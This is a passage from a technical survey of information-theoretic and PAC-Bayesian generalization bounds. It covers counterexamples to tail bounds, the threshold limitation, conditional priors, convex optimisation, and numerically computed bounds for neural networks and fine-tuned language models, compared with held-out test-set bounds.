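The counterexample of Harutyunyan and colleagues works for any training set size that is a power of two. Take $n=4$, and let the inputs be the 4,096 bit strings of length 12, all equally likely. A hypothesis is a division of these strings into 1,024 groups of four. The learner picks at random among the divisions in which its four training strings form a group. If a training string occurs twice, which happens with probability 0.15%, the learner picks at random among all divisions. The loss on a string is 1 if the strings in its group contain an odd number of ones in total, and 0 otherwise.

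The four training strings share a group, so they all have the same loss, and the training loss is 0 or 1 with about equal probability. About half of the other groups are odd, so the population loss is close to 1/2. The gap is about $+1/2$ on half of the training sets and about $-1/2$ on the rest, and its mean is zero.

Someone who sees the hypothesis knows that the training set is one of its groups, but not which one. Every string belongs to exactly one group, so all strings are equally likely to be the $i$th training example. The hypothesis is therefore independent of each single example, and $I(W;Z_i)=0$. It still carries about 23 nats of information about the training set as a whole, because the hypothesis and any one training string together determine the other three.

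The expectation bound is zero here, which is correct. A tail bound based on single examples would have to give this learner the same guarantee as a learner that ignores its data. With enough possible strings, the construction gives gaps of about 1/2 however large $n$ is, so no useful bound of this kind can hold. PAC-Bayesian bounds fail as well as single-draw bounds, because all the hypotheses that the learner might return on a given training set have the same training loss and nearly the same population loss. Replacing the relative entropy with another divergence doesn't help, since $P(W|Z_i)$ and $P_W$ are identical.

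In the random-subset setting, the outcome depends on what the observer knows. The two strings of one pair give no information about which one the learner used. An observer who has all eight strings can check which of the 16 possible training sets forms a group. Information about single coins can therefore still support a tail bound if it is conditioned on all $2n$ examples. But knowing all $2n$ examples hardly helps an observer who sees only the losses on one pair, once there are many possible strings.

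### Why pairs are enough

The square of the gap contains products of two examples' losses:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)^2]=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,k}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(L(W)-\ell(W,Z_i))(L(W)-\ell(W,Z_k))\bigr].$$

The terms with $i\ne k$ depend on how $W$ varies with two examples together. In the counterexample, $I(W;Z_i,Z_k)$ is about 7.2 nats, because the hypothesis and one training string leave only three candidates for another. For losses between 0 and 1, Harutyunyan and colleagues prove

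$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)^2]\le\frac1n+\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i\ne k}\sqrt{2I(W;Z_i,Z_k)} .$$

Markov's inequality turns this into a weak tail bound. For the learner that averages 10,000 Gaussian draws, the bound on the absolute gap is 0.53 at $\delta=0.05$, about a hundred times the expectation bound. Hellström and Durisi found a similar contrast in the random-subset setting. Their bound on the average gap is tightest when each subset contains one pair, but their bound on the squared gap exceeds 1 unless the subsets contain more than 16 pairs.

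Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that their example is unusual because they designed the learner to capture no information about single examples, and because its training loss is often above its population loss, which is rare in practice. If the training loss never exceeded the population loss, the mean absolute gap would equal the expected gap, so information about single examples would bound it. Markov's inequality would then give a tail bound with a factor of $1/\delta$.

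### Blocks of examples

Frey and colleagues show that a logarithm cannot replace this factor in general, even when the gap is never negative. They split the training set into $n/m$ blocks $B_j$ of $m$ examples each. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any prior $Q$ chosen without the data,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\le\sqrt{\frac1{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n/m}\mathbb{E}\bigl[D(P(W|B_j)\,\|\,Q)\bigr]} .$$

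The paper prints $4n$ where Pinsker's inequality gives $2n$. $P(W|B_j)$ is the learner's output distribution given only block $j$, averaged over the other blocks. A single block containing all the data gives the usual bound, which is infinite for the Gaussian average. Two blocks give a bound of 0.0071, and blocks of one example give 0.005.

Smaller blocks can give a worse bound. The sum equals $\sum_jI(W;B_j)+\frac nm D(P_W\|Q)$. Splitting the blocks further never increases the first term, but the second term includes $D(P_W\|Q)$ once per block, so it grows with the number of blocks when the prior $Q$ is badly chosen.

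For the tail, Frey and colleagues construct a learner similar to the memoriser whose dataset determines when it memorises. With $n=10{,}000$ and blocks of one example, there are about 276,000 equally likely inputs, three of which are marked. The learner returns a function with loss 0 everywhere unless the first training input is marked. In that case, it returns a function with loss 0 on the remaining 9,999 training inputs and loss 1 on all other inputs. This happens with probability 0.0000109, and the gap is then about 0.96.

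Each example alone carries little information about this learner's output. The first example determines only whether the learner memorises. Each of the others carries some information about the memorised function, but the learner hardly ever memorises. With a suitable prior, the sum in the bound is only about 3.4 nats, so the expected gap is at most 0.013. Adding $\log(1/\delta)$ to the sum would give a limit of 0.027 at $\delta=0.00001$, but that limit is false because the gap reaches 0.96 with a probability slightly above $\delta$.

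The theorem covers blocks whose share of the data tends to zero as $n$ grows, and tail bounds of the form $A_n+B_n\log(1/\delta)$ with $A_n$ tending to zero. On this problem, such a bound fails for large $n$ if $B_n$ shrinks faster than $1/\log n$, even though the expectation bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

Using the relative entropies for the observed blocks doesn't help either. When the learner memorises, these relative entropies add up to at most about 13 nats, whereas the relative entropy given the whole training set is about 42,000 nats. The usual PAC-Bayesian bound is therefore useless on those datasets, as it should be. Both counterexamples show a problem specific to the tails. The information in single examples or small blocks correctly bounds the average gap, but it doesn't measure how the gap varies between runs.

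### Thresholds on a line

The next failure affects even bounds on the average loss. It concerns threshold functions on the points $1,\dots,N$, which label the points above a cut-off as positive. This class is one of the easiest to learn. Whatever $N$ is, a learner that returns any cut-off consistent with its examples needs fewer than 50 examples to get the population loss below 1/4 with 99% probability.

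Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that the standard PAC-Bayesian bound cannot explain why thresholds are learnable. For any number of examples, any learner and any number $K$, a large enough domain has a distribution, with labels given by a threshold, such that with probability at least 1/16 over the training set, either the posterior's population loss exceeds 1/4 or its relative entropy to the prior exceeds $K$. This is true for every prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. The result also covers learners that add noise or return functions other than thresholds, whereas the earlier lower bound of Bassily and colleagues covered only learners that return a threshold fitting all their examples.

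A simple learner shows where the relative entropy comes from. It returns the largest training input labelled negative as its cut-off, and the true cut-off is in the middle of $N=10^{12}$ points. With 10,000 examples, the returned cut-off is typically about $10^8$ points from the true one, and its exact position carries about 19 nats of information. Each thousandfold increase in $N$ adds 6.9 nats. The learner could avoid this growth by rounding its answer to a coarse grid, but it would then fail on a distribution whose inputs all lie between two grid points.

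No single distribution makes the bound fail for every learner, because if the distribution is known, a uniform prior over a short list of sufficiently accurate cut-offs gives a good bound. Livni and Moran therefore construct a distribution for each learner. They use Ramsey theory, the study of large regular patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. It implies that every large enough domain contains a large set $R$ on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order and labels of the training points, and hardly on their values.

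Suppose the inputs are uniform over $R$ and the true cut-off is in the middle. A successful learner must predict mostly "negative" at the low end and mostly "positive" at the high end. Its average prediction hardly changes between two neighbouring training points, since only the order matters. So the average prediction must jump by at least about $1/n$ at one of the $n$ training points. If that point moves elsewhere between its neighbours, the jump moves with it. The point's location can therefore be inferred from the posterior, and no fixed prior can be close to the posteriors for every possible location. Up to smaller factors, the relative entropy is at least of order $(\log|R|)/n^2$, which grows without limit as $|R|$ does.

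The domains in the proof are far larger than those computers use. To guarantee a large $R$, $N$ must still be huge after its logarithm is taken $n$ times. With cut-offs stored as 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior gives a KL term of only 44 nats. For $n=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and zero training loss, the Maurer–Langford–Seeger bound on the population loss is then 0.0053.

The information measure causes this failure. If the relative entropy is very large on a constant fraction of training sets, its mean is very large too, so the mutual information of a successful learner is unbounded. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that predicts one example at a time. Such classes contain copies of the thresholds on arbitrarily large domains.

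### A prior that depends on the inputs

Grünwald and colleagues respond with conditional priors, which can depend on all $2n$ examples in the random-subset setting. Given the $2n$ inputs, the learner that returns the smallest positive training input as its threshold has at most $2n+1$ possible outputs, one for each input and one for a training set without positive examples. With a uniform prior over these outputs, the relative entropy is at most $\log(2n+1)$, or about 9.9 for $n=10{,}000$, however large the domain. Every class of VC dimension $d$ has a learner for which the relative entropy, like the CMI, is at most of order $d\log n$.

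The reply holds both in expectation and in probability. The version in probability has an extra term of order $1/\sqrt n$ that doesn't involve the relative entropy. Grünwald and colleagues explain that such a term is generally unavoidable, because even a single fixed hypothesis has random gaps of this size between its training and test loss. But the constants in their theorem are large. The extra term is at least $173\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$, which at $\delta=0.05$ exceeds 1 until $n$ reaches about 270,000.

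The tail bounds derived earlier for the random-subset setting can use the same prior and have much smaller constants. For the threshold learner with 10,000 examples and an overall $\delta$ of 0.05, the bound for zero training loss limits the test loss to 0.0020. The relative deviation step then limits the population loss to 0.0039. Alquier considers that conditional priors solve the threshold problem.

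### Convex optimisation in high dimensions

Bounds that condition on $2n$ examples can still fail. In stochastic convex optimisation, the hypothesis is a vector $w$ in the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^d$. The loss on each example is convex in $w$ and changes by at most a constant times the distance $w$ moves. Some learners, including stochastic gradient descent, reach a population loss within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the best possible, whatever the dimension.

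Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, proved that bounds based on mutual information, CMI or PAC-Bayesian relative entropy, including several variants, cannot establish the best worst-case rates for gradient descent. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved a limitation for mutual information that applies to every learner. If a learner needs $n$ examples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best population loss, then on some distribution

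$$I(W;Z)\ge\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i)\ge c\,\frac{d}{\varepsilon^5n^6}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $c$ is a constant. For a learner with the optimal $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, the right side is of order $d/n^{3.5}$. Both the total information and the information in single examples therefore grow with the dimension, while the number of examples needed for learning does not.

Livni's hard problem is to estimate a mean. Each example $z$ has independent coordinates equal to $\pm1/\sqrt d$, and the loss is $\|w-z\|^2$. Writing $\bar z$ for the average training example, we get

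$$\mathrm{gen}(w,Z)=2\,w\cdot(\bar z-\mathbb{E}[z]).$$

The expected length of $\bar z-\mathbb{E}[z]$ is at most $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. For $n=10{,}000$, the largest gap over the unit ball therefore averages at most 0.02. Replacing one example moves $\bar z$ by at most $2/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality implies that, with probability at least 0.95, the gap is at most 0.069 throughout the ball.

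The information-based bound is much worse. Suppose the learner returns $\bar z$, each coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, and $d$ is one million. The mutual information is then about 5.3 million nats. The loss of a fixed hypothesis varies over a range of at most 4, so $\sigma=2$ is valid, and Xu and Raginsky's bound is 65. The true expected gap is 0.0002. Adding enough noise to raise the expected loss by 0.01 reduces the information to about 5,000 nats, but the bound is still 2.0. It also grows with the square root of the dimension.

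Much of the looseness comes from using the range of the loss. The coordinates are independent, so the loss of a fixed hypothesis in the unit ball is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=2/\sqrt d$. With this value, the same formula gives 0.065 for the averaging learner in every dimension. But using this value requires knowing that the coordinates are independent.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) proves that every learner within $\varepsilon$ of the best population loss has a CMI of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ on some problem. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction, the lower bound is of order $1/\varepsilon$. At the optimal number of examples $n$, both lower bounds are proportional to $n$, so the slow CMI bound doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. The construction uses a dimension that grows at least as fast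 as $n^4\log n$ in the published version, or $n^2\log n$ in a later one.

For the averaging learner with $n=10{,}000$ and $d=10^8$, the inner product of $\bar z$ with a training example is about 0.0001, while with a new example it is zero, give or take 0.000001. An observer can therefore tell almost perfectly which member of each pair the learner used, so the CMI is close to its maximum of $n\log2$. The observer can also tell from the losses alone, so the evaluated CMI is equally large. Both measures are large when the two examples in each pair can be reliably told apart, even if their losses differ very little.

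The information measure, combined with a worst-case range for the loss, causes these failures. They are not specific to tail bounds, since the expectation bounds also fail and a simple uniform argument gives a good tail bound.

### Projection before measurement

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, replied in October 2025 by measuring the information in a simplified copy of the hypothesis. A random matrix $\Theta$, drawn independently of the data, projects $W$ to a few dimensions. Noise or rounding then turns the result into a coarser vector $\hat W$, and $\Theta\hat W$ is the simplified hypothesis in the original space. If its losses on any two examples differ by at most $C$, a simplified form of their bound is

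$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{gen}(W,Z)]\le C\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\hat W;S|\tilde Z,\Theta)}{n}}+\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on how much the expected gap of $W$ exceeds that of $\Theta\hat W$. A coarser copy carries less information but may increase $\epsilon$.

For the loss $-w\cdot z$, with $w$ and $z$ in the unit ball, projection to a single dimension is enough. The gap is linear in the hypothesis, and $\Theta\hat W$ equals $W$ on average, so the expected gap hardly changes. The resulting bound is $8/\sqrt n$ for every learner, distribution and dimension. For $n=10{,}000$ this is 0.08, while the direct argument using the average example gives 0.01. Sefidgaran and colleagues also apply the method to Livni's problem and to the strongly convex one, because the extra squared terms in those losses cancel in the gap. For a wider family of problems that need not be convex, their bound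 falls only as $n^{-1/4}$.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also respond to a claim about memorisation by Attias and colleagues, that on some problems every accurate learner's output allows an adversary to identify a large share of the training examples. They show that one can replace any learner's output with a projected copy that has nearly the same expected generalisation gap and doesn't allow an adversary to do this. The two results are compatible because the copy can lie far outside the unit ball, whereas the result of Attias and colleagues requires hypotheses of bounded length.

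The October 2025 result bounds the expected gap and is not a tail bound. Its condition on $\epsilon$ is also an average over training sets, so the original hypothesis and its copy may have very different gaps on a particular training set. A tail version would have to limit that difference with high probability.

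## Bounds computed for neural networks

Researchers built the learning problems above to make bounds fail. To find out how good a bound is for ordinary networks trained on ordinary data, one has to compute it. A bound on an error rate is nonvacuous if it is below 1, since no error rate can exceed 1.

### From a trained network to a number

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first nonvacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. They scaled up a method that Langford and Caruana had applied to networks with two hidden units, and later experiments follow much the same procedure. They trained one network, which had 471,000 weights and a hidden layer of 600 units, on 55,000 MNIST images to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9.

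The posterior starts as a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight. Gradient descent then adjusts the means and variances to minimise a square-root PAC-Bayesian bound, with a smooth loss in place of the error rate. The resulting variances indicate how much noise can be added to each weight without greatly increasing the loss.

The prior is a Gaussian centred on the random initial weights, with the same variance $\tau^2$ for every weight. Centring it on zero instead would add more than 100,000 to the relative entropy at $\tau^2=e^{-6}$, the value at which the optimisation starts, because the initial weights are not zero.

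The best $\tau^2$ depends on the trained weights, so choosing it requires a union bound over the possible values. Dziugaite and Roy allow the values $0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for $j=1,2,\dots$ and give the $j$th a failure probability of $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$, so that the probabilities add up to $\delta$. For $\tau^2=e^{-6}$, $j$ is about 370, and choosing $\tau^2$ this way adds about 12 to the numerator of the bound.

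The average training error over the posterior is estimated from a sample of 150,000 networks. Adding about 0.0014 to the estimate to allow for sampling error gives 0.028, which is an upper bound on the average training error with probability at least 0.99.

The relative entropy is 5,144, or about 0.011 per weight. The union bound and the confidence term add 27, and dividing the total by 54,999 gives 0.094. The largest $p$ with $\mathrm{kl}(0.028\|p)\le0.094$ is 0.161, which is the published bound. The square-root form would give 0.245.

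The PAC-Bayesian guarantee holds with probability 0.965 and applies to a classifier that draws new weights for every prediction. That classifier had a test error of 0.034, compared with 0.018 for the original network without noise. Across six architectures with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, the bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223. When Dziugaite and Roy replaced the labels with random binary labels, the relative entropy rose to 201,131 and the bound to 1.352. A bound above 1 is vacuous, which is appropriate in this case because the test error was about one half.

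### Priors that have seen some of the data

A better bound needs a better prior, and *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) shows that finding one can require training data even when the data distribution is known. Its example is a linear classifier trained on 100 noisy examples with a shrinking step size, so the early examples influence the weights most. The best prior that ignores the training set is the posterior averaged over all possible training sets, and it gives a vacuous bound. If the prior may depend on the first 24 examples and the bound is evaluated on the other 76, the average bound is about 0.15.

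For neural networks, Dziugaite and colleagues centre the posterior on the weights that stochastic gradient descent finds using all the data. They centre the prior on the weights from a second run, which uses only the first part of the data but has the same initial weights and order of examples. They compute the bound on the rest of the data. In all three combinations of network and dataset, the best bound came from a prior that used some data. Their best bound on ten-class MNIST was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best earlier bound, from Zhou and colleagues in 2019. The bounds became looser when they trained the network to a lower training error. They suggest that the extra training changes the weights in ways that cannot be predicted from the second run.

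### The random-subset experiment of 2020

Hellström and Durisi used the random-subset setting, the other route to an informed prior, and evaluated their slow and fast bounds on two networks. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network with 431,080 weights, and the network written 600² has two hidden layers of 600 units and 837,610 weights. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Each dataset has 60,000 training images, which served as the $2n$ examples, so each network trained on $n=30{,}000$.

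The posterior was a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the same standard deviation for every weight. Hellström and Durisi chose the largest standard deviation, to one significant digit, that changed the training loss by no more than a set threshold, usually 0.05 for MNIST and 0.10 for Fashion-MNIST.

The centre of the prior was the average of the final weights from ten training runs, all with the same initial weights. The prior's standard deviation could take 27 values, each with a slow and a fast bound. All 54 bounds had to hold together, so each received a failure probability of 0.05/54 to give 95% confidence overall. Since $\log54$ is about 4, this correction raises the fast bound by only 0.0004.

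The table shows their best bounds next to the values that they read from the graphs of Dziugaite and colleagues.

| Network and data | Hellström and Durisi | Dziugaite and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.15 | about 0.13 |
| 600², MNIST | 0.19 | about 0.18 |
| LeNet-5, Fashion-MNIST | 0.35 | about 0.36 |

Hellström and Durisi consider the two sets of results indistinguishable given the error bars. However, the left column bounds the loss on the 30,000 images that the network did not train on, while the right column bounds the population loss. Using Hoeffding's inequality to convert the left column to bounds on the population loss would add about 0.008 to each value. Both papers show the corresponding test errors only as curves.

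The PAC-Bayesian and single-draw values were numerically indistinguishable. This fits the earlier calculation for Gaussians with equal variances, where a change of one standard deviation in the log ratio moves the fast bound by only 0.003 at a relative entropy of 600.

The single-draw bound is also safer to rely on here because it does not need the average training loss, which Hellström and Durisi estimated from only five sampled networks without correcting for sampling error. Their PAC-Bayesian figures are therefore, strictly speaking, estimates. With the correction that Dziugaite and Roy used, an observed average of 0.05 over five networks would only show that the true average is below 0.73. That correction allows for networks that differ widely from one another, which these presumably did not.

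The fast bound tended to be slightly lower than the slow bound on MNIST and slightly higher on Fashion-MNIST, where the training losses and relative entropies were larger. Both bounds fell at a similar pace as $n$ grew. If the relative entropy had been nearly constant, the fast bound would have fallen much more quickly than the slow one, so Hellström and Durisi conclude that the relative entropy grows almost linearly with $n$. For small training sets the bounds were vacuous, although the networks generalised almost perfectly.

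With momentum and a fixed learning rate, longer training first improved the bounds and then made them worse as the training error of the noiseless network approached 0.001. Raising the MNIST threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 allowed more noise and gave better bounds, but the noisier networks made more errors on new images.

### Random labels

Hellström and Durisi also trained LeNet-5 on the two-class version of MNIST after replacing some of the labels with random ones.

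| Share of random labels | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.090 | 0.081 |
| Test loss | 0.216 | 0.364 | 0.461 | 0.494 |
| Slow bound | 5.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| Fast bound | 44.5 | 141.0 | 160.1 | 200.4 |

The bounds rise with the test loss, but they are all vacuous. The slow bound is about 25 times the test loss throughout.

We can calculate the relative entropy from either bound. It is about 15 nats per training example with 25% random labels and 67 with 100%. If the prior were the exact average posterior $P(W|\tilde Z)$, the relative entropy could not exceed $\log2\approx0.69$ nats per example. Most of the excess therefore comes from the Gaussian approximation to that prior, not from what the network memorised. But the exact prior would not necessarily make the bound useful, because at 0.69 nats per example the slow bound for fully random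 labels would still be about 1.26.

### Training on the bound

Most of the posteriors above start from a network trained in the usual way. One can instead minimise the bound from the start, with a prior learned from part of the data. Dziugaite and colleagues did this for ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The resulting posterior had an average error of about 0.20 and a PAC-Bayesian bound of about 0.23 at 95% confidence. Ordinary training of the same network gave an error of about 0.16.

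*Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) reports much lower values on ten-class MNIST. Half of the 60,000 training images determined the centre of the prior. Training of the posterior started at the prior and used all the images, with objectives that approximate the binary relative entropy more closely than the square-root bound does. A four-layer convolutional network reached a bound of 0.0155 with a test error of 0.0104, and a fully connected network reached a bound of 0.0279 with a test error of 0.0202. Both bounds are PAC-Bayesian and hold with a stated probability of 0.965.

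The learned prior accounts for most of the improvement. When the prior stayed at the random initial weights, the best bounds were 0.2165 for the convolutional network (test error 0.0513) and 0.3155 for the fully connected one (test error 0.0921). With the learned prior, the relative entropy between the convolutional network's posterior and prior was only a few nats, so the posterior hardly moved from the prior.

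The published figures for learned priors match the Maurer–Langford–Seeger (MLS) formula with 60,000 examples, but the formula should count only the 30,000 images not used to learn the prior. With 30,000, the bounds would be about 0.016 to 0.017 for the convolutional network and 0.029 to 0.032 for the fully connected one. The published figures also omit the union bound over the priors tried in the search, which has an insignificant effect according to the paper.

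Later work has refined the objectives. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) proves a lower bound on the binary relative entropy that leads to

$$L(P)\le\hat L(P,Z)+\sqrt{2\hat L(P,Z)\,b}+b,$$

where $b$ is the right side of the MLS bound. The earlier formula of Tolstikhin and Seldin has $2b$ as its last term. In the running example, with a training loss of 0.02 and $b=0.0508$, the new formula gives 0.116 and the old one 0.167. Solving the MLS bound numerically still gives less, 0.0995.

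### Compression bounds for language models

Compressing a network can also keep the complexity term small, without adding noise to the weights. If a network can be stored in $C$ bits, a prior that favours short descriptions gives it a probability of roughly $2^{-C}$, so the complexity term is about $C\log2$. The bound then applies to individual networks with fixed weights, and holds for every network that the code can describe. It applies to the compressed network, not the original.

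Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, use this idea for language models with billions of parameters. They study fine-tuning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The code only has to describe the change to the pre-trained model. For rewards between 0 and 1, $n$ training prompts and $k$ sampled answers per prompt, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, every update $w$ satisfies

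$$R(w)\ge\hat R(w)-\Bigl(1+\frac1{\sqrt k}\Bigr)\sqrt{\frac{C\log2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is the expected reward on new prompts and $\hat R$ is the average reward on the training prompts.

A language model with fixed weights still gives random answers, and their distribution depends on the weights. The proof handles this by adding random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the model's score for each possible next token and picking the token with the highest total. The resulting answers have the same distribution as in ordinary sampling. Each answer is then a deterministic function of the prompt, the weights and noise that doesn't depend on the weights.

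The bound is useful only for updates of very few bits. With 10,000 prompts, many answers per prompt and $\delta=0.05$, a 100-bit update lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and a 1,000-bit update lowers it by 19. An ordinary fine-tuning update with a million 16-bit numbers has 16 million bits, which would be far more than enough to make the bound vacuous.

Zhu and colleagues therefore first train a teacher model by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on its size. They then train a student to imitate the teacher, using an update with very few trainable numbers, in the extreme case just one, and round the update to shorten its description further. Only the final update's description length counts in the theorem, so the teacher adds nothing to the bound. On average, the students' updates were 14,796 times as compressible as the teachers', and the students kept 84–97%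 of the teachers' accuracy.

The tasks were mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and translating questions into database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's accuracy and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's actual accuracy. These guarantees assume that the pre-trained model did not depend on the training prompts. If its pre-training data included those prompts, the prior would depend on the examples that the bound uses.

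Bounds on how well a language model predicts text are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its complexity term on the active features in a learned dictionary and measures the loss in bits per token. A model that guesses uniformly among all tokens has a loss of 15.62 bits with GPT-2 Small's vocabulary and 17.97 bits with Gemma-2B's.

| Model | Size of calibration set | Observed loss | Bound | Uniform guessing |
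|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 15.42 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small is nonvacuous but weak. A loss that high corresponds to guessing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, whereas the observed loss corresponds to guessing among about 165.

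### The held-out alternative

A test set gives a guarantee with far less work. If a classifier is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, its number of test errors has a binomial distribution. Guan and colleagues describe the test-set bound as a confidence interval for that distribution. The table compares the published training-set bounds with the 95% confidence upper limit that the same error rate would give on 10,000 test images.

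| Network and data | Training-set bound | Test error | Binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, two-class MNIST (2017) | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, random prior (2020) | 0.2165 | 0.0513 | 0.055 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, learned prior (2020) | 0.0279 | 0.0202 | 0.023 |
| Convolutional, MNIST, learned prior (2020) | 0.0155 | 0.0104 | 0.012 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10, learned prior (2020) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.207 |

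The test-set bounds in the table use extra images, but a test-set bound is still tighter than the training-set bounds if its images have to come out of the training set. In the MNIST experiments with learned priors, the network at the centre of the prior already had the same test error as the final posterior, 0.0104 for the convolutional network. The other 30,000 training images could have served as a test set for it. If its error rate on those images were the same, the binomial limit would be 0.0114.

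The same paper also reports results for the convolutional network trained in the standard way, with only 2,400 images held back for validation. The network's test error was 0.0092. A separate test set of 2,400 images with that error rate gives an upper bound of 0.013. This network is more accurate than the one with the PAC-Bayesian bound and has a stronger guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues show that, for language models too, the bound needs only a Hoeffding term and no compression term when it is computed on labelled prompts from a different distribution, because those prompts played no part in choosing the update. The same reasoning applies to held-out prompts from the original distribution. With 1,000 of them, the guaranteed accuracy is 3.9 percentage points below the observed accuracy, and the model does not need to be compressed.

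One advantage of a training-set bound is that it can be used as a training objective or to compare settings without a validation set. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* found a clear positive correlation between the bound and the test error. Still, a test set can also be used for many comparisons if a slightly looser bound is acceptable. Picking the best of 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 images raises the binomial limit in the MNIST example from 0.012 to 0.015.

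The better reason to compute a training-set bound is to find out why a network generalises. Dziugaite and colleagues recommend a held-out bound to anyone who only wants the tightest guarantee, but call it "useless for understanding" because it shows that a classifier generalises but not why. The 2017 bound, by contrast, shows that adding a good deal of noise to the trained weights reduces accuracy only slightly, and that this property is enough to guarantee an error below 0.161. The fine-tuning bounds show that an update of very few bits can account for most of the improvement in accuracy.

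The tightest bounds come from priors trained on half the data, and such a prior is already a good classifier. The small relative entropy between the posterior and the prior shows that further training changed little, but it doesn't explain why training on that first half produced a network that works on new images.

Some uses of the theory need no numerical bound. In *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) value information-theoretic bounds because they show how the average error depends on the amount of training data and justify training objectives that penalise the relative entropy to a prior. They note that these bounds give no usable measure of uncertainty for an individual input, so for that they use conformal prediction, which uses separate calibration data to produce sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability.
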